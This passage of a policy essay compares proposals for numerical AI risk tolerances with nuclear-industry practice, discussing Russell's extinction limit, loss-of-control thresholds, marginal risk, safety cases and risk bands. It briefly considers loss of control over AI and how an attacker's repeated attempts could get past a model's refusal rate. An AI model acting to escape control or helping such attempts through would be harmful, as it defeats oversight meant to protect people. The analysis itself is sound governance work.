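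Collman and colleagues wanted each company to estimate the total risk it was creating, the reliability of its safeguards and the error rates of its tests. They also wanted it to say how much remaining risk it would accept and how it had reached each figure. The figures could change over time and need not appear in the framework. If a company would not publish them, it could at least show them to auditors and regulators with the power to stop dangerous work.

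One objection is that critics would call the numbers wrong. Collman and colleagues replied that inviting such criticism was partly the purpose. They thought even a guess to the nearest power of ten would help, since people should act differently on a 20 percent chance of disaster than on 2 percent or 0.2 percent. They would also have accepted a company's statement that it saw a 5 percent chance of catastrophe happening in some way it had not anticipated.

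Nobody could verify that last figure, since even the Lewis reviewers could not agree on how much WASH-1400 had missed. For AI, a number for unforeseen dangers would reflect little more than its author's beliefs. It would still constrain the author, because a company that had written 5 percent would find it hard to call the overall risk "low" in the same document.

The reviewers expected honest figures to be high enough to discourage investors and alarm politicians. This may be why companies avoid publishing them, but it also shows that the reviewers had decided the result of the calculation in advance. A more optimistic developer could publish a very small number in good faith, and people might find it reassuring, as many found the NRC's number in 1975.

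### Russell's limit

Some leaders of AI companies have publicly estimated the risk from AI. According to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 percent, Elon Musk at 20 percent and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10 percent. As reported there, the figures cover no particular period or model, so nobody could compare them with a risk limit.

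In the same article Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a limit. He reasoned that if society accepts a one in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Multiplying these figures gives an assumed risk of about one in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10 percent over a century.

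Russell's figure was for extinction. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports a related demand that developers show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control of a system is below a strictly defined threshold. The two limits need not be equal, because people might lose control and regain it. If one in ten losses of control led to extinction, an extinction limit of one in 100 million per year would allow one loss of control in 10 million years.

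The derivation is weak. Koch gives Russell's accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million, ten times the figure in the other article, and the NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000. Starting from the NRC's figure and keeping Russell's ratios would make the limit for extinction 1,000 times looser. The ratios are also hard to defend, since most meltdowns would kill few people or none. However, one in 100 million is not absurdly strict as a limit on each person's yearly risk of death. It is 50 times stricter than the NRC's objective for prompt deaths and would allow 80 expected deaths a year among eight billion people.

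The greater difficulty is proving that a system meets the limit. Ruling out a rate above one in 100 million per year with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million years without an accident. Engineers would instead have to understand a system well enough to show from its design that it could not fail more often than that. Russell told the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. No developer could do so with today's methods, so the limit would work as a ban. Russell would probably accept that, since he signed a letter calling for a ban in October 2025.

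Campos and the MIRI writers mostly asked companies for numbers, whereas Russell wants governments to choose them. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence".

### The case against relying on estimates

Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds but give a fuller account of the objections than most opponents do. Past incidents supply little data, and engineers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about terrorists, hostile states and weak points in infrastructure.

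A limit also creates an incentive to estimate low. Suppose an attack has five steps and assessors believe that an attacker with a model's help has a 40 percent chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 1 percent. If the assessors lower each figure to 25 percent, the result falls to about 0.1 percent, and no single judgement looks dishonest. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, so that nobody can control the overall estimate. This would work less well if all the assessors worked for a company that wanted a low estimate.

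Some developers have acted on similar doubts. Cohere left several dangers out of its framework, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision, especially when officials use it to compare different kinds of danger or divide a budget. They add that a single score would hide the many interacting scenarios that may make up a risk such as loss of control.

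False precision can mean too many digits or too narrow a range. WASH-1400's main result, one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, had one significant digit, so rounding it would not have helped. The harm came from the study's understated uncertainty and from the NRC's use of the study to reassure the public. The commissioners wrote in their 1986 safety goals that quantitative methods make uncertainty visible but do not cause it.

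The commissioners' point applies to AI. A company that calls a risk "low" is no more certain than one that puts it between one in 100 and one in 10,000, but only the range shows readers how uncertain the estimate is.

People do drop the error bars when they repeat numbers, as they did with the NRC's. But officials had also reassured the public with phrases such as "exceedingly low" and "very low", which critics could not recalculate.

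Later nuclear practice gives more support to the worry about gaming, since plant owners used their own risk assessments to request fewer tests. At Davis-Besse, however, the risk estimate exceeded the NRC's guideline and officials let the reactor run anyway. If a company or regulator may override a number, it protects the public only when those who override it are held accountable.

### Using numbers to set capability thresholds

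Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise. A company should first state how much risk it will accept and use that figure to help set its capability thresholds. It should then rely mainly on those thresholds to decide whether to release a model, because tests of capability are much less uncertain than estimates of harm.

In a hypothetical example, a company will accept one extra successful bioweapon attack in 10,000 years because of its model. It believes that ten groups a year attempt such an attack and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. A model that doubled each group's chance would add one attack in 10,000 years, the most the company will accept. The company therefore sets its threshold at the test results that experts associate with a doubling, and requires safeguards for any model that reaches it. If the safeguards removed nine-tenths of the model's help,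 the company could release a model that would raise each group's chance elevenfold without them.

The calculation still relies on weak estimates. If 100 groups are trying instead of ten, the threshold allows ten times as much risk as the company intended. But the company has to choose its tolerance and threshold before it knows how its next model will score, which makes it harder to decide afterward that whatever the model did is acceptable. Measuring all dangers in the same unit also shows whether the company is treating one more leniently than another. Without a common unit, it might hold back a model for a modest risk of mass persuasion while releasing one with a larger risk of cyberattack.

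The NRC's staff similarly used limits on core damage and large early releases in place of the health objectives. A simpler measure can evidently differ from the tolerance it replaces by a factor of ten or more, as the core damage limit did, and still be useful.

Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a threshold that was estimated to allow too much risk if the model's benefits were large or there was good reason to distrust the estimate. Because any company could find such a reason, they propose that exceeding a risk threshold should at least oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to carry out further tests with outsiders.

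They do not say what the tolerance should be, and other industries offer little guidance. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey they cite found accepted frequencies from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country, which is a 100,000-fold range. The total risk accepted also depends on whether a limit covers each danger separately or all of them together. American rocket launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. An AI company that set a separate limit for each of four dangers would be accepting the sum of the four limits.

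Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the acceptable level of risk, but they encourage companies to start experimenting. A company that did so would still be setting its own standard.

### Safety cases without a regulator

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, object to that arrangement. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of nuclear and military safety without the limits that gave it meaning.

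Khlaaf and Myers West rely mainly on Chauncey Starr, the engineer who later proposed safety goals for the electricity industry. Starr held that in a democracy an expert's role ends with estimating the risk, and that public institutions then weigh it against the benefits. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that developers who choose the risk tolerance themselves have taken over a public decision, including how many deaths are acceptable.

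The safety case is their clearest example of borrowed language. In older industries, engineers begin with a limit for a specific use, then assemble evidence that the system meets it. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company would instead use a safety case to set its target for the strength of safeguards. This reverses the order, and a safety case cannot show that a system meets a target if it was also used to set that target. OpenAI's new procedures, which use safety cases to judge whether protections are "sufficient", have the same weakness unless OpenAI has a separate limit.

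Khlaaf and Myers West also question whether it makes sense to certify a general-purpose model. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. A language model might help a student with an essay or an officer choose a target. A single probability for "the model" would combine uses whose risks have little in common, which is also a problem for Campos's and MIRI's demands. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military use, where they fear that officials will see familiar terms and approve systems that nobody has properly assessed.

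The claim that historical safety limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation is too generous to the older institutions. The AEC kept its safety analyses internal, and the NRC took public comments on its safety goals but did not make the goals binding. Starr was working for the electricity companies' research body when he proposed his upper bound on risk.

Starr's conduct was consistent with his rule, though, because he was proposing a figure to a regulator that could reject it. An AI developer that publishes a risk tolerance has no such regulator, except to some extent the AI Office in Europe. This is a bigger problem than the use of borrowed terms such as "safety case", because developers would still be approving their own models if they dropped those terms.

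Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risk from AI as speculative, while Russell and the MIRI writers regard it as the main reason to act. Both sides agree that developers should have to meet stated limits.

### How people read probability words

Some people prefer to describe probabilities in words because doing so seems to commit them to less than giving a number would. Climate scientists have tested how well that works. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, "unlikely" means a chance below 33 percent and "very unlikely" means a chance below 10 percent.

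The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability each one conveyed. In an American experiment published in 2009, the answers differed considerably from the official meanings, even among people who were shown the IPCC's definitions. A larger study in 2014 covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers gave probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, taking "very unlikely" events to be more probable and "very likely" events to be less probable. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the word in each sentence, the answers moved closer to the intended meanings.

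The participants were members of the public reading about the climate, and an AI regulator might read a safety report more carefully. The participants also overestimated small probabilities, which counts against the criticism that words lull people. But the experiments undermine the idea that a word is a cautious substitute for a number, because writer and reader can attach different numbers to the same word without noticing.

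This problem is worse in AI developers' risk assessments. Anthropic rates risks as "very low" or "low" but, unlike the IPCC, does not define its terms numerically. The probabilities may also be far smaller than those in climate reports. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean one chance in ten has no ordinary words left to distinguish one in 1,000 from one in a million.

### Marginal risk

A company can avoid estimating the total risk by estimating only the risk its own model adds. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think companies should usually limit this added risk. They would state it as an absolute increase, not a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. They warn that companies must define the baseline clearly. If it includes competitors' models,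 each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 a year, and every developer promises not to release a model that raises it by more than 10 percent. Five companies each release four models a year, and each model raises the chance by the full 10 percent. The table shows the yearly chance of catastrophe under two ways of measuring the 10 percent.

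| Releases | 10 percent of the current risk | 10 percent of the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | about 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20 (one year) | about 1 in 1,500 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 40 (two years) | about 1 in 220 | 1 in 2,000 |

Even if every company keeps its promise, the risk is 45 times higher after two years when the baseline moves with each release. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which industry-wide risk grows undetected. With a fixed baseline, the risk is still five times higher after two years because the permitted increases add up.

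The NRC also allows small increases in risk, but for all except the smallest increases, the owner must show that the plant's total core damage frequency is below one in 10,000 per year. A similar rule for AI would require someone to estimate the combined risk from all developers' models, and no single company has the information to do so.

Marginal risk is still a reasonable measure of the effect of one company's decision, but it cannot show whether the industry as a whole has become too dangerous.

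### Between a word and a number

A developer or regulator could state a risk in more ways than "low" or "one in 20,000". The table lists some of them, with invented figures.

| Form | Example | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year | Give a clear answer when the limit lies inside the range |
| Order-of-magnitude band | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year | Separate risks within a band |
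| Relative comparison | Three times the risk of the previous model | Show whether either risk is acceptable |
| Limit without a claim to have met it | No more than 1 in 10,000 a year, not yet demonstrated | Protect anyone unless missing the limit has consequences |

A range is the most honest way to state a risk estimate, but there must be a rule for comparing it with a limit. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000, and the developer is 90 percent confident that the risk lies within the range in the table, with a median estimate of one in 10,000. If the estimates follow the lognormal curve that WASH-1400 used, the mean is about 2.7 in 10,000, and the model fails the NRC's test, which compares the mean with the limit. It would fail by much more under Commissioner Bernthal's proposal to require 90 percent confidence. A developer that compared the median with the limit could say the model had barely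 passed.

Bands suit estimates that are accurate only to the nearest power of ten. Engineers already use them to rate safety equipment, on a scale of safety integrity levels that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce. Equipment at the lowest level fails between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and equipment at the highest between 0.001 and 0.01 percent. xAI's aim of answering fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests would allow a failure rate of nearly 5 percent, which falls in the lowest band. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent.

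Numerical risk bands can be added, unlike verbal descriptions of risk. If four dangers each have a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, they add up to between 4 in 10,000 and 4 in 1,000, so a developer would have to admit that the total might belong in the next band up.

Relative comparisons are easier to defend than absolute estimates, and the NRC's commissioners kept them in 1979 after withdrawing support for WASH-1400's estimate of overall risk. Anthropic could have said roughly how much riskier its models had become when it changed a rating from "very low" to "low". But comparing each model only with the one before it has the same flaw as a moving baseline.

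The last form in the table is closest to what the NRC did in 1986, when it published numerical objectives despite its earlier doubts that anyone could verify them at a particular plant. A developer could state a limit and admit that it cannot show its models meet it. Campos proposed a weaker version in 2023, in which companies would open their policies by saying they could not show the measures were sufficient. Companies have little commercial reason to volunteer such a statement, so a regulator would probably have to require it. The regulator would also have to decide what a developer must do until it can show that its models meet the limit. It could start with the duties that Koessler and colleagues suggest, such as notifying the regulator and paying for outside tests.
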